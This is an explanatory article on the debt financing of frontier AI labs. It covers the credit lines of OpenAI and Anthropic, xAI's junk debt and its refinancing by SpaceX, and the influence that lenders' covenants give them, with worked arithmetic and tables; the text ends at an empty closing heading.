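# Debt financing of frontier AI labs and lenders' influence over them

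## How debt differs from equity, and the parts of a loan

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best available capability. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok, now part of the rocket company SpaceX) were funded in their early years mostly by equity, meaning money from investors who buy shares. They now borrow as well, both directly and through other companies that take on debt to buy chips and build data centres for them. Shareholders own part of a company and of its future profits, while lenders are owed repayment by a fixed date, with interest, and have certain rights if the company breaks the loan agreement. How much influence those rights give lenders over a lab's decisions, such as how soon to release a model and charge for it, depends on how much the lab has borrowed and on what terms.

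### What lenders and shareholders receive

If a company owes its lenders an amount D on a single date, and the whole company is worth V on that date, the lenders receive the smaller of the two, min(V, D). The shareholders keep the rest, max(V − D, 0).

Suppose a lab owes $10 billion. If its products sell and the company is worth $50 billion when the debt falls due, the lenders collect $10 billion and the shareholders own the other $40 billion. At $500 billion, the lenders still collect $10 billion and the shareholders own the other $490 billion. If a competitor takes its customers and the company is worth only $6 billion, the lenders get all of it but lose $4 billion, and the shareholders get nothing. At $2 billion, the shareholders still get nothing and the lenders lose $8 billion. Lenders therefore worry mostly about how badly things can go, while shareholders think more about how well,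 which affects how much risk each would like the company to take. *Corporate Investment Appraisal* (Raposo, 2016) sets out the general formula for these payoffs and warns that it disregards bankruptcy costs. Lending is a little riskier than the formula suggests, because lawyers' fees and departing customers reduce the company's value before anyone collects.

Lenders use the same arithmetic to price a loan. Suppose they give the $50 billion outcome an 80% chance and the $6 billion outcome a 20% chance. On average they will collect 0.8 × $10 billion + 0.2 × $6 billion = $9.2 billion, so even if they charge nothing for the wait, they will lend at most $9.2 billion today in return for a promise of $10 billion. That is interest of about 8.7%, all of it compensation for the 20% chance that the company cannot pay in full.

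Shareholders usually vote for the directors, and in the United States directors often have a legal duty to act in the shareholders' interests. Directors have no such duty to lenders, as the research firm Covenant Review (2026) points out in its glossary of lending terms, so lenders have to write their protection into the contract. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on stated terms, which places it between debt and equity. Leverage is the amount of debt relative to a company's value, so it can rise without new borrowing if that value falls. For example, $10 billion of debt is 20% of a company's value when the company is worth $50 billion, and 80% if its value falls to $12.5 billion.

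### Maturity, interest and the order of repayment

A loan's maturity is the date by which the borrower must have repaid it. Under some loans, the borrower repays in instalments before then. With bonds, which are debts split into tradable pieces and sold to investors, the borrower usually pays only interest until maturity and then owes the full sum at once. Few companies keep that much cash on hand, so they refinance, meaning they pay off the old debt with new money. They therefore depend on someone being willing to lend or invest when the debt comes due. A company may also refinance early if its debt has become too expensive. A bridge loan is a short loan that both sides expect the borrower to replace soon with longer debt or the proceeds of selling shares.

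Most large bank loans carry a floating interest rate, which is a benchmark plus a negotiated margin. For dollar loans the benchmark is usually SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. According to its *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*, the New York Fed publishes SOFR each business day, calculating it as a volume-weighted median of actual transactions. If SOFR is 4% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the borrower pays 6%, or $60 million a year in interest on a $1 billion loan, and that amount rises or falls with SOFR. Bonds more often have a fixed rate.

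A secured lender has a claim on particular assets, the collateral, and can under certain conditions seize and sell them if the borrower does not pay. An unsecured lender has only the company's general promise to pay. In the earlier example, the lab owes $10 billion and is worth $6 billion. Suppose its chips secure $4 billion of the debt. If the chips sell for $4 billion, the secured lenders recover everything, and the unsecured lenders divide the remaining $2 billion among claims of $6 billion, receiving about 33 cents on the dollar. If the chips sell for only $3 billion, the secured lenders are still owed $1 billion, which becomes an unsecured claim like the others. The lab's other $3 billion of value is then divided among $7 billion of claims, which gives about 43 cents on the dollar.

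Lenders can also agree among themselves on the order in which they are repaid. They divide a debt into tranches, each with its own interest rate and place in that order. The senior tranche is repaid in full before the junior one receives anything, so junior lenders charge more. Under the absolute priority rule in US bankruptcy law, shareholders generally receive nothing until every class of lender has been repaid in full. The order also depends on which company in a group borrowed the money. A parent owns only the shares of its subsidiary, so the subsidiary's own lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's assets. The parent's lenders come after them unless the subsidiary has guaranteed the parent's debt.

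Rating agencies, mainly Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Grades of BBB− and above (Baa3 on Moody's scale) count as investment grade. Anything lower is called "high yield" or "junk". Some investors are allowed to hold little or no junk debt, so a company rated below investment grade has fewer potential lenders and pays higher interest.

### Covenants and default

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract to do something, such as send the lenders accounts every quarter, or not to do something, such as pledge the same chips to someone else. A maintenance covenant is a financial test that the borrower must pass at regular dates, such as holding at least $2 billion in cash at the end of each quarter. A borrower can fail it just by having a bad quarter. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower takes a step such as borrowing more or paying a dividend.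 For example, if a company may add debt only while its earnings are at least twice its interest bill, a collapse in earnings stops it from adding debt but does not breach the covenant.

In traditional loans, failing a maintenance test can shift control rights to the lenders, whereas crossing the threshold of an incurrence covenant only restricts some of the borrower's actions, according to the Boston Fed paper *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*. Borrowers with stronger credit agree to lighter covenants. In *High Yield vs Investment Grade Covenants*, the lawyers Azarkh and Dougherty attribute the heavier covenants on junk bonds largely to the issuers' weaker credit, and Covenant Review calls the phrase "investment grade covenants" an oxymoron.

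A default is a missed payment or other breach of the contract. For many breaches, the borrower first gets a cure period to fix the problem. If it does not, the breach becomes an "event of default" and the lenders may use their remedies. The most important remedy is acceleration, in which the lenders declare the whole debt due immediately. Accelerating a loan normally takes a majority of the lenders, while accelerating a junk bond takes holders of 25% to 30% of it. A cross-default clause makes certain defaults on one debt count as a default on another, so a dispute with one lender can let the others use their remedies too. Junk bonds typically have a milder version, cross-acceleration, which applies only once other lenders have accelerated their debt or the borrower has failed to repay it at maturity.

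### Why startups usually sell shares

If a young company has a 90% chance of ending up worthless, the payoff formula shows that a lender who is promised $10 million will collect $1 million on average. To break even, the lender could lend only $1 million, which means charging 900% interest. Hardly any borrower who meant to repay would accept that rate. Shareholders can still profit from investing in many such companies, because if one in ten ends up worth a hundred times what its investors paid, that gain covers the losses on the other nine many times over.

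*Venture Debt* (Morse, 2024) reports that lenders are wary of startups because startups rarely have positive cash flow to make payments, they often fail, and their collateral is mostly intangible and sells poorly after a failure. Lenders tend to turn such borrowers away rather than look for an interest rate high enough to cover the risk. *Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014), a research review, adds that the only way to learn whether an idea works is often to fund an attempt, and that much of an innovative company's value is knowledge that leaves when its employees do.

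Established companies borrow mostly against the cash flow of their business, which startups lack. *Anatomy of Corporate Borrowing Constraints* (Lian and Ma, 2020) found that 80% of the debt of US non-financial companies, by value, is based on cash flow from continuing operations, and only 20% on specific assets that a lender could sell. Cash-flow lenders commonly cap a company's total debt at a multiple of its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Under a cap of five times EBITDA, a company with EBITDA of $1 billion could owe up to $5 billion, while a company with negative EBITDA could not borrow at all. Among small firms, many of which have low or negative earnings, the median share of debt based on cash flow is below 10%.

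Venture debt is a sizeable exception. According to Morse, over a third of startups take on some while they are raising venture capital, and it makes up about 15% of venture equity and venture debt combined. Founders like it because they keep a larger share of the company than if they had sold more stock. Some lenders take patents as collateral, but lenders mostly expect to be repaid from the startup's next sale of shares, and they rely on venture capital firms to send them companies likely to get that far. This kind of lending therefore works only while equity investors keep investing. Kerr and Nanda find that banks matter more to innovation than older research suggested, but they judge bank finance better suited to larger, mature companies with cash flow and collateral.

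### What changed for AI labs

The largest labs now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise from investors alone. Their revenue also makes them look less like startups than they did. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. Lenders have long made loans to unprofitable software businesses on the strength of their recurring revenue, so they already had a way to deal with companies that have sales but no profits.

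Revenue explains only part of the change, so something else must have reassured investors. Epoch AI cautions that fast growth is no substitute for a long record of stable cash flow, and investors arranged much of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips and data centres in early 2026, before its revenue rose sharply.

One such thing was collateral. A lender would struggle to sell a research team, but it could sell racks of chips or a finished data centre with a power connection to another user. In the earlier example, if saleable assets raised what lenders recover in the bad outcome from $6 billion to $9 billion, the break-even interest rate would fall from 8.7% to about 2%. Chips are not ideal collateral, because they lose value as faster ones arrive. And if a lab failed because demand for AI had slumped, its lenders would probably be selling chips at the same time as other labs' lenders.

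The other was rich partners, who can provide backstops. A backstop is a third party's promise to cover part of the lenders' loss, max(D − V, 0) in the notation above, if the payer defaults. Google and the chip company Broadcom have both given backstops for Anthropic's computing capacity. They earn more as Anthropic installs more of the chips they develop. They also have longer histories and more varied sources of cash than any lab, so lenders who doubt Anthropic's credit can rely on theirs. The partner pays only if the payer defaults, so a backstop transfers risk to the partner but does not remove it.

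### How borrowed money reaches a lab

A bank line, formally a revolving credit facility, lets a lab borrow money up to a limit, repay it and borrow it again. The lab pays interest on what it has borrowed and a small commitment fee on the rest, often between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. At those rates, a lab that has a $1 billion line but has borrowed nothing pays $1 million to $5 million a year in fees.

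With ordinary loans and bonds, the lab or its parent company receives the cash and owes the debt itself. It can spend the money fairly freely within its covenants, and its lenders have a claim on the company.

A lab can use borrowed money indirectly by leasing. Investors lend to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, which buys the chips or pays for the building and rents them to the lab. The rent covers the SPV's interest and gradually repays its debt, and the equipment or building serves as collateral. Because the SPV is the borrower, the lab's loans alone understate what it has promised to pay. The lab's fixed obligations, the payments it owes regardless of revenue, include interest, rent and any compute it has contracted to buy.

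A company that sells chips or computing services to a lab may also lend it the money to pay for them. The supplier then has an interest both in selling more to the lab and in being repaid.

Besides these four routes, cloud companies and data-centre developers sign long contracts to serve a lab, then borrow in their own names against the payments they expect, to build what they promised. The lab owes those lenders nothing, but if it falls behind on its bills, a partner could default on its own loan.

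## Bank credit lines at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI arranged a $4 billion revolving credit facility in October 2024, and Anthropic arranged one of $2.5 billion in May 2025. OpenAI has since enlarged its facility, and by September 2026 Anthropic was close to arranging a much larger one. By then, both labs were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Banks earn large fees for running IPOs, which helps explain why they have been willing to lend to loss-making labs at low rates.

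### How a revolving credit facility works

A group of banks, called a syndicate, commits to lend up to a fixed sum for a fixed number of years. Each bank promises only its own share, so if one fails to lend its share, the others do not have to cover it. One bank acts as administrative agent and passes money and notices between the borrower and the other banks.

From then on the borrower owes the commitment fee. To draw money, it sends the agent a notice, usually a few days ahead, and confirms that it meets the agreement's conditions. Normally it must not be in default, and what it told the banks about itself at signing (for example, that its accounts are accurate) must still be true. Some agreements also require that nothing has seriously damaged the business since its last accounts. Stronger borrowers often have to confirm that only at signing.

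The borrower pays interest on drawn money at the benchmark plus the margin but does not have to repay it in fixed instalments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025). Some lines can also be used for letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay someone else, such as a landlord, if the company does not. In a 2026 filing, the chip company AMD describes a facility that allows up to $250 million of these letters. Each letter reduces the amount left to borrow, so a company can use up part of its line without receiving any cash.

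The banks have no duty to renew a credit line when it expires, and borrowers usually try to extend or replace one well before then, partly because accountants class debt due within twelve months as a current liability, which makes a company's finances look tighter.

The table shows roughly what the two labs' lines would cost per year. It assumes a commitment fee of 0.2%, SOFR of 4% and a margin of one percentage point. Only the margin is based on reports about the labs, and only for OpenAI's original line.

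| Credit line | Limit | Yearly fee if undrawn | Yearly interest if fully drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $4 billion | $8 million | $200 million |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | about $5.2 billion | about $10 million | about $260 million |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $2.5 billion | $5 million | $125 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (reported) | $15 billion | $30 million | $750 million |

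If OpenAI had drawn half of its original $4 billion credit line, it would have paid $100 million in interest and $4 million in fees. An unused line costs so little that it works like insurance against running short of cash, as long as the banks lend when asked.

### OpenAI's line

OpenAI's *New Credit Facility Enhances Financial Flexibility* (2024) names nine lenders: JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Santander, Wells Fargo, SMBC, UBS and HSBC. Many of them were also OpenAI's customers. The company had just raised $6.6 billion from investors, and it added the undrawn $4 billion credit line to that sum when it announced more than $10 billion in liquidity.

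CNBC reported at the time that OpenAI's credit line was unsecured and had a three-year term and an interest rate of SOFR plus one percentage point. SOFR was then about 5%, so OpenAI would have paid about 6% on anything it drew. OpenAI also had an option to add $2 billion, according to SFNet's *Anthropic Closes $2.5 Billion Credit Facility* (2025).

In March 2026, OpenAI added two banks to its credit line, raising the limit to $4.7 billion, according to 杨's *怕错过OpenAI IPO？*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Bank of America then added $520 million, its first loan to the company, according to Reuters' *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* (2026). That brought the total to about $5.2 billion.

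OpenAI had not drawn on its credit line when it signed the agreement in 2024, and Outlook Business' *Anthropic may expand credit facility beyond 10 bn ahead of IPO* still described it as undrawn in August 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has borrowed since then, but it has had other sources of cash. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion, more than twice the size of the credit line, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

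OpenAI's three-year credit line, signed in October 2024, matures in October 2027, unless the banks extended the term when they enlarged it. If OpenAI owes nothing then, the banks' commitment ends and the company loses a reserve of about $5 billion. If it has drawn the full amount, it must repay $5.2 billion or refinance. It will probably try to replace the line well before then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also puts its IPO in 2027, so it may negotiate both with the same banks at once.

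### Anthropic's line

Anthropic's original facility runs from May 2025 to May 2030. Its lenders were Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Royal Bank of Canada and Mitsubishi UFJ. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

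Anthropic's plan to enlarge its bank credit line grew quickly. In July 2026 the company was discussing new credit lines of a few billion dollars, according to Pau's *Anthropic in Talks to Add Billions to Bank Credit Line*. By mid-August the target was about $10 billion, and banks were competing so hard to take part that the total looked likely to exceed it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In September, Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October* reported that the company was finalising a $15 billion line.

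Anthropic asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each, the next group for about $1 billion and the rest for $750 million or less. *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, gives these figures and names seventeen banks. The total would be $15 billion if six of them lent $1.25 billion each, four lent $1 billion each and the other seven averaged $500 million, though the actual split may well be different.

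Anthropic had little immediate need for the money. According to Parekh's summary of its prospectus, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, almost nine times the planned credit line. Its operations also generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of the year. But the company has promised to buy a great deal of computing power over the next decade, and a credit line is a cheap reserve in case investors become less willing to fund it.

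The contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus on October 26, 2026 include a credit agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A search did not find the agreement's terms, so the final size, maturity, pricing and drawn amount of Anthropic's credit line are unconfirmed. The $15 billion figure comes from unnamed people describing a deal that was not yet final.

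### Why banks lend cheaply to labs that lose money

OpenAI's banks would have earned little for their risk at one percentage point over SOFR. If a bank borrows at roughly SOFR and would lose 60% of an unsecured loan in a default, the margin covers expected losses only when the chance of default is below about 1.7% a year, since 1.7% of 60% is about 1%. At a 1.7% chance of default, nothing would be left for the bank's staff costs or profit.

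The banks could reasonably have thought the risk was that low. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so a fully drawn line would have equalled about 2.5% of the company's value. The larger line equals about 0.4% of the November 2026 valuation. In min(V, D), V could fall a very long way before it reached D. But a lab's valuation is a poor guide to what lenders would recover if the lab failed. It depends on investors' hopes for future profits, which would disappear first, and the lab's landlords and computing suppliers would also have claims.

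The other reason is the fees from IPOs. Underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares to investors, keep a percentage of the money raised. SpaceX raised $86.2 billion in its IPO in June 2026, and Anthropic hoped to match or exceed that. If Anthropic raised $80 billion, the underwriters charged 1%, and one of the lead banks received 15% of the fees, that bank would earn $120 million. If the same bank had committed $1.25 billion to the credit line, it would earn only $2.5 million a year from it, assuming an annual fee of 0.2%.

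Leading a big IPO also raises a bank's position in the industry's rankings, which helps it win other clients. 财联社 reports that JPMorgan topped Bloomberg's 2026 ranking for US share offerings partly because of its work for SpaceX. A bank may also hope to manage the wealth of employees whose shares have become valuable. Bank of America owns Merrill, one of the largest wealth management firms.

Companies usually settle their credit lines before they finalise the banks' roles in an IPO, so a bank has to decide how much to lend while it is still competing for the better-paid IPO work. SpaceX raised its line from $1.5 billion to $5 billion a month before its IPO, and largely the same banks worked on both. Morgan Stanley was due to lead Anthropic's enlarged line, with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citi in major roles, and press reports had already named all four as the main underwriters of its IPO.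 The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the US filing required before a public share sale, lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the first two underwriters.

The overlap does not prove that lending helps banks win IPO work, because few banks are big enough to do either job for companies of this size, and many of the same names would appear on both lists anyway. 杨 writes that banks expect their loans to help them compete for IPOs, but that no written agreement links the two. US law forbids a bank from making a loan conditional on the borrower hiring it as an underwriter, but a borrower can still choose to favour its lenders.

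Bank of America is a better test because it changed its mind. It stayed out of OpenAI's credit line in October 2024 and again in March 2026. A year before it lent, its executives doubted that companies spending so heavily could sustain their business model, according to 第一财经's *美银向OpenAI提供5.2亿美元授信额度 希望在IPO中争取一席之地* (2026). It lent OpenAI $520 million in July 2026, when OpenAI had already hired Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to help with its confidential IPO filing and was talking to other banks about joining them. Two months later, Bank of America was among the banks expected to lend to Anthropic.

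The bank probably had other reasons for changing its mind besides the IPO. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $157 billion to $852 billion since the first deal, which made a loan of this size look safer. 杨 also cites unnamed people who said that in March the bank had needed more time to study the company and get internal approval. Still, this notably cautious lender had found reasons to wait for almost two years, until it risked missing a possibly record-breaking IPO.

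### What influence an undrawn line gives

If a lab has not drawn on its credit line, the bank has no debt to call in. The bank's main threat is to refuse to lend in the future, which does not worry a lab with plenty of money. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in June, and losing its whole $15 billion credit line would not have reduced that amount.

Competition for IPO work further weakens the banks' influence over the labs. A bank that made awkward demands about a lab's products could lose a fee worth far more than the loan, and other banks would take its place. Press accounts of these deals describe banks seeking bigger roles in the IPOs, but not a say in when a model comes out or what it costs.

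The lenders would also find it hard to act together. Cancelling a line after a default usually takes the agreement of lenders holding more than half of the total commitments. In the hypothetical split above, the six largest banks would hold exactly half of Anthropic's line, so at least seven would have to agree.

The banks would have more influence over a lab that ran short of cash. For example, a lab with $4 billion in the bank and losses of $2 billion a month could last two months, or four and a half if it could draw on a $5 billion credit line. But the same losses might also have put it in breach of a covenant, such as a minimum cash balance, so that it no longer met the conditions for drawing. The covenants in Anthropic's credit agreement therefore matter more than the cost of its line.

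The banks could then waive the breach in return for concessions such as a higher margin, collateral or tighter limits on spending. Such terms could affect the lab's AI models without mentioning them, because a lab with two months of cash has a strong reason to release whatever it can sell, or to cut research that will not earn money soon. Its IPO would probably be on hold, so the banks would have less to lose by being strict.

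A lab that expects trouble can draw its whole credit line early, while it still meets the conditions, so that the banks cannot later refuse to lend. In the example, the lab would then have $9 billion in cash and $5 billion of debt, with interest of about $250 million a year at the rates assumed earlier. If it later breached a covenant, the banks could demand repayment when the lab could least afford it.

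## xAI's loans and bonds, and their refinancing by SpaceX

xAI borrowed in a riskier way than OpenAI or Anthropic. In June 2025 it took $5 billion in cash from investors in junk debt, at interest rates of around 12%. It had also just merged with the social network X, which owed about $12.5 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies as well as SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Within five months SpaceX had replaced all of this debt with bonds of its own, at a little over half the interest rate.

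### X's debt from the Twitter purchase

Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Banks led by Morgan Stanley lent part of the money. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before its IPO, X borrowed $6.7 billion as a seven-year loan and $6 billion as two bridge loans. The banks had planned to sell this debt to investors but could not for years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs* (2026).

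X's contract removed most of the bargaining power that lenders normally have when a bridge loan falls due and the borrower needs new money by a fixed date. Any bridge loans X had not repaid by a set date would have turned automatically into longer loans due in 2029 and 2030. The interest rates rose by half a percentage point every three months, but were capped at 9.5% on one loan and 13% on the other. The banks held debt they did not want, with no early date on which they could demand repayment.

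In February and April 2025, X replaced the bridge loans with a new loan of just under $6 billion at a fixed 9.5%, and the banks sold their holdings. xAI bought X in March, paying $33 billion in its own shares. X's debt came with it, but X remained the borrower and its assets the collateral. Those assets had a book value of $42.1 billion at the end of 2025, but a buyer might have paid much less for a social network whose advertising revenue had fallen by almost $600 million in 2024.

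### xAI's own $5 billion

xAI's borrowing in June 2025 had three parts: $3 billion of bonds at a fixed 12.5%, a $1 billion loan at the same rate, and a $1 billion loan at SOFR plus 7.25 percentage points. All of it fell due in June 2030.

The bonds were secured, and the loans were "first lien", giving the lenders first claim on the collateral. Several xAI subsidiaries guaranteed the debt, including CTC Property, the company behind its data-centre campus. In its notes on the debt, SpaceX does not list the assets xAI pledged. It says xAI was in compliance with its covenants at the end of 2025 but does not describe them, so it is unclear whether xAI had to pass any regular financial tests.

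According to The Next Web, demand was modest by the standards of the junk-debt market, which helps explain the high rates. Octus' *SpaceX Lines Up $20B Goldman Sachs-Led Bridge Loan* (2026) lists funds run by Apollo, Fidelity and Vista among the holders. These private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies and often accept more risk than banks do.

The lenders also negotiated prepayment penalties. xAI owed an extra 6.25% of the principal if it repaid the bonds before July 2027, and an extra 3% on the loans if it repaid them before the end of June 2027. Without such penalties, a risky borrower can refinance at a lower rate as soon as its prospects improve, so the lender would not earn much on its good loans to offset the losses on its bad ones.

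The table shows X and xAI's debt at the end of 2025, excluding equipment financing and a few old Twitter bonds. The interest is an estimate that assumes SOFR of 3.7%.

| Debt | Owed ($ million) | Interest rate | Due | Interest per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X floating-rate loan | 6,504 | SOFR + 6.5 points | 2029 | 663 |
| X fixed-rate loan | 5,966 | 9.5% | 2029 | 567 |
| xAI bonds | 3,000 | 12.5% | 2030 | 375 |
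| xAI fixed-rate loan | 995 | 12.5% | 2030 | 124 |
| xAI floating-rate loan | 995 | SOFR + 7.25 points | 2030 | 109 |
| Total | 17,460 | 10.5% on average | | 1,838 |

X and xAI together had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, and this interest would have taken about 57% of it. They were already losing $1.2 billion before interest, depreciation and share-based pay, so they could pay their lenders only with money from investors. xAI raised $20 billion by selling shares in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026). That would have covered nearly eleven years of interest, but xAI also needed the money for chips.

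### How refinancing gives lenders influence

He and Xiong (2012), in *Rollover Risk and Credit Risk*, built a model of a company that refinances its bonds a few at a time as they mature. Leaving out taxes, the cash that remains for its shareholders over a short period is

δV − C + (d − p)

Here δV is the cash the business generates, C is the interest, p is the debt falling due, and d is what investors pay for the replacement bonds. If d is less than p, the shareholders have to make up the difference.

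For example, a company might owe $10 billion when investors will pay only 90 cents for each dollar of new bonds. If a tenth of its debt falls due this year, its shareholders have to put in $100 million. If all of it falls due, they have to put in $1 billion. They will do so only if their shares are worth more than the money they add. So a company can default because bonds have become hard to sell, even if its business is no worse, and the danger is greater when its debt is short-term.

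In the model, the company sells its new bonds at the market price without bargaining. A real lab with a few large lenders would probably negotiate, and the result would depend on whether it could get money elsewhere. If it owes $5 billion next month and another bank offers to lend at 6%, its current lender cannot charge much more than 6%. If nobody else will lend and investors will not buy shares, the lender can demand almost any terms that shareholders would prefer to a default, such as a much higher rate, collateral or a cut in spending.

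By this standard, the lenders to X and xAI had little influence at the start of 2026. The whole SpaceX group, including xAI, had less than $2.5 billion of debt due before 2029, and xAI had just raised $20 billion. SpaceX also estimated that xAI's $3 billion of bonds were worth almost $3.2 billion at the end of 2025, which implies that investors would by then have accepted a rate below 12.5%. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) correctly described xAI as having heavy debts and little revenue compared with SpaceX, but repaying those debts was probably less urgent than finding a way to pay for the next round of chips without borrowing at 12% again.

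### The merger and the bridge loan

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, mostly with its own shares. The purchase immediately put SpaceX in default on its bank credit line, because the credit agreement limited how much SpaceX's subsidiaries could owe, and the debts of X and xAI exceeded that limit. SpaceX had not borrowed anything on the line, so the banks could only refuse future loans or ask for something in return for their consent.

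On March 2 the banks waived the default and changed the agreement to allow a refinancing. SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan the same day. Its lenders included Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Octus also names these five as the lead banks for SpaceX's planned IPO, so they had good reason not to act on the default.

The bridge loan was unsecured and ran for 18 months, until September 2027. SpaceX could extend it twice, by three months each time, for a fee of $50 million per extension if it still owed the full amount. The interest rate was SOFR plus 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points, depending on SpaceX's credit rating, and came to 4.58% at the end of March. SpaceX had to pay small additional fees if it kept the loan for more than a year.

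The contract required SpaceX to repay the loan with the proceeds of certain new borrowing and, if it went public, with the IPO proceeds within six months of receiving them. Wang and French (2026), in *SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing*, explain that SpaceX had to use the IPO money only if it had not repaid the loan from other sources by then.

The covenants limited new collateral for other lenders and borrowing by subsidiaries. They also barred SpaceX from selling Starlink, its satellite internet business, or changing the nature of its business. None of the terms that SpaceX describes concerned AI models. The banks evidently cared more about Starlink, since SpaceX's internet division had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while its AI division, which consisted of X and xAI, lost $6.4 billion.

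SpaceX used the bridge loan to pay off all five debts in the table. At the end-of-2025 balances, the prepayment penalties would have been about $670 million, including $425 million for X's fixed-rate loan. An investor who bought xAI's bonds when they were issued would have earned about 8.3% in interest over the eight months until they were repaid, plus 6.25% from the penalty. SpaceX could recover the cost of the penalties in about eight months, because borrowing $17.46 billion at 4.58% costs about $800 million a year, roughly $1 billion less than before.

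SpaceX's new loan replaced debts due in 2029 and 2030 with one due in 2027, which He and Xiong's model implies would make the company more vulnerable to a bad bond market. But SpaceX held $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of March, and it expected to raise far more within months.

### The IPO and the bond sale

SpaceX's IPO closed on June 15, and by June 19 the company had $100.8 billion in cash, according to Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) announces inaugural offering of senior unsecured notes* (2026). That was enough to repay the bridge loan five times.

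Instead, SpaceX kept the IPO money and sold $25 billion of bonds on June 23. Davis Polk's *SpaceX $25 billion inaugural senior notes offering*, an announcement by the underwriters' law firm, calls it the largest first sale of investment-grade bonds by any company. SpaceX (2026) lists five tranches, all unsecured and equal in the order of repayment:

| Amount | Interest rate | Due | Interest per year |
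|---|---|---|---|
| $7.0 billion | 5.350% | 2031 | $375 million |
| $6.0 billion | 5.650% | 2033 | $339 million |
| $6.0 billion | 5.875% | 2036 | $353 million |
| $2.5 billion | 6.600% | 2046 | $165 million |
| $3.5 billion | 6.650% | 2056 | $233 million |

Orders for the bonds peaked at $89 billion, more than three and a half times the amount on offer, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026). SpaceX's shares had lost about a quarter of their value over three recent trading days. Peak orders exaggerate demand somewhat, because investors often ask for more bonds than they expect to get and can withdraw if the interest rate falls. Still, SpaceX had a strong bargaining position, because it could have cancelled the sale and repaid the banks with its own cash if investors had demanded a 9% interest rate.

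The bonds cost $1.46 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 5.9%. That is only about $370 million less than X and xAI had been paying, because SpaceX borrowed $7.5 billion more. On the original $17.46 billion, the new rate saves about $820 million a year. The bridge loan, which SpaceX kept for less than four months, had cut the interest bill in half, to around $900 million, and some press reports give that figure for the refinancing.

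SpaceX pays about $550 million a year more on the bonds than it would have on the bridge loan. Roughly $290 million of that is interest on the extra $5 billion it borrowed. The other $260 million or so is the price of borrowing for longer, since SpaceX does not have to repay any of the bonds until 2031.

### How much SpaceX owes

Press reports give very different totals for SpaceX's debt, mainly because they refer to different dates and some include leases. The Information reported that the company's debt rose from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, while Wang and French gave a total of $22.05 billion for the end of 2024. SpaceX's filing shows that $22.05 billion was the total at the end of 2025, excluding finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit.

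| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $12.6 billion | December 2024 | Debt |
| $14.2 billion | December 2024 | Debt and finance leases |
| $22.0 billion | December 2025 | Debt, including $4.5 billion for xAI's chip lease from the investment firm Valor |
| $23.3 billion | December 2025 | The same debt and finance leases |
| $20.1 billion | March 2, 2026 | Apparently the bridge loan and little else |
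| $29.1 billion | March 31, 2026 | Debt, including about $9 billion of equipment financing |
| $38.0 billion | September 2026 | Debt, including the $25 billion of bonds and about $12.9 billion for chip leases |

The September total comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The figures for debt without finance leases are the most comparable, and they rose from $12.6 billion to $38.0 billion in 21 months. They exclude the chip financing that SpaceX arranged later in the year. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) describes about $44 billion of notes to buy chips for SpaceX, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) reports a leasing arrangement with Apollo of up to $51.3 billion.

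### Who bears the risk now

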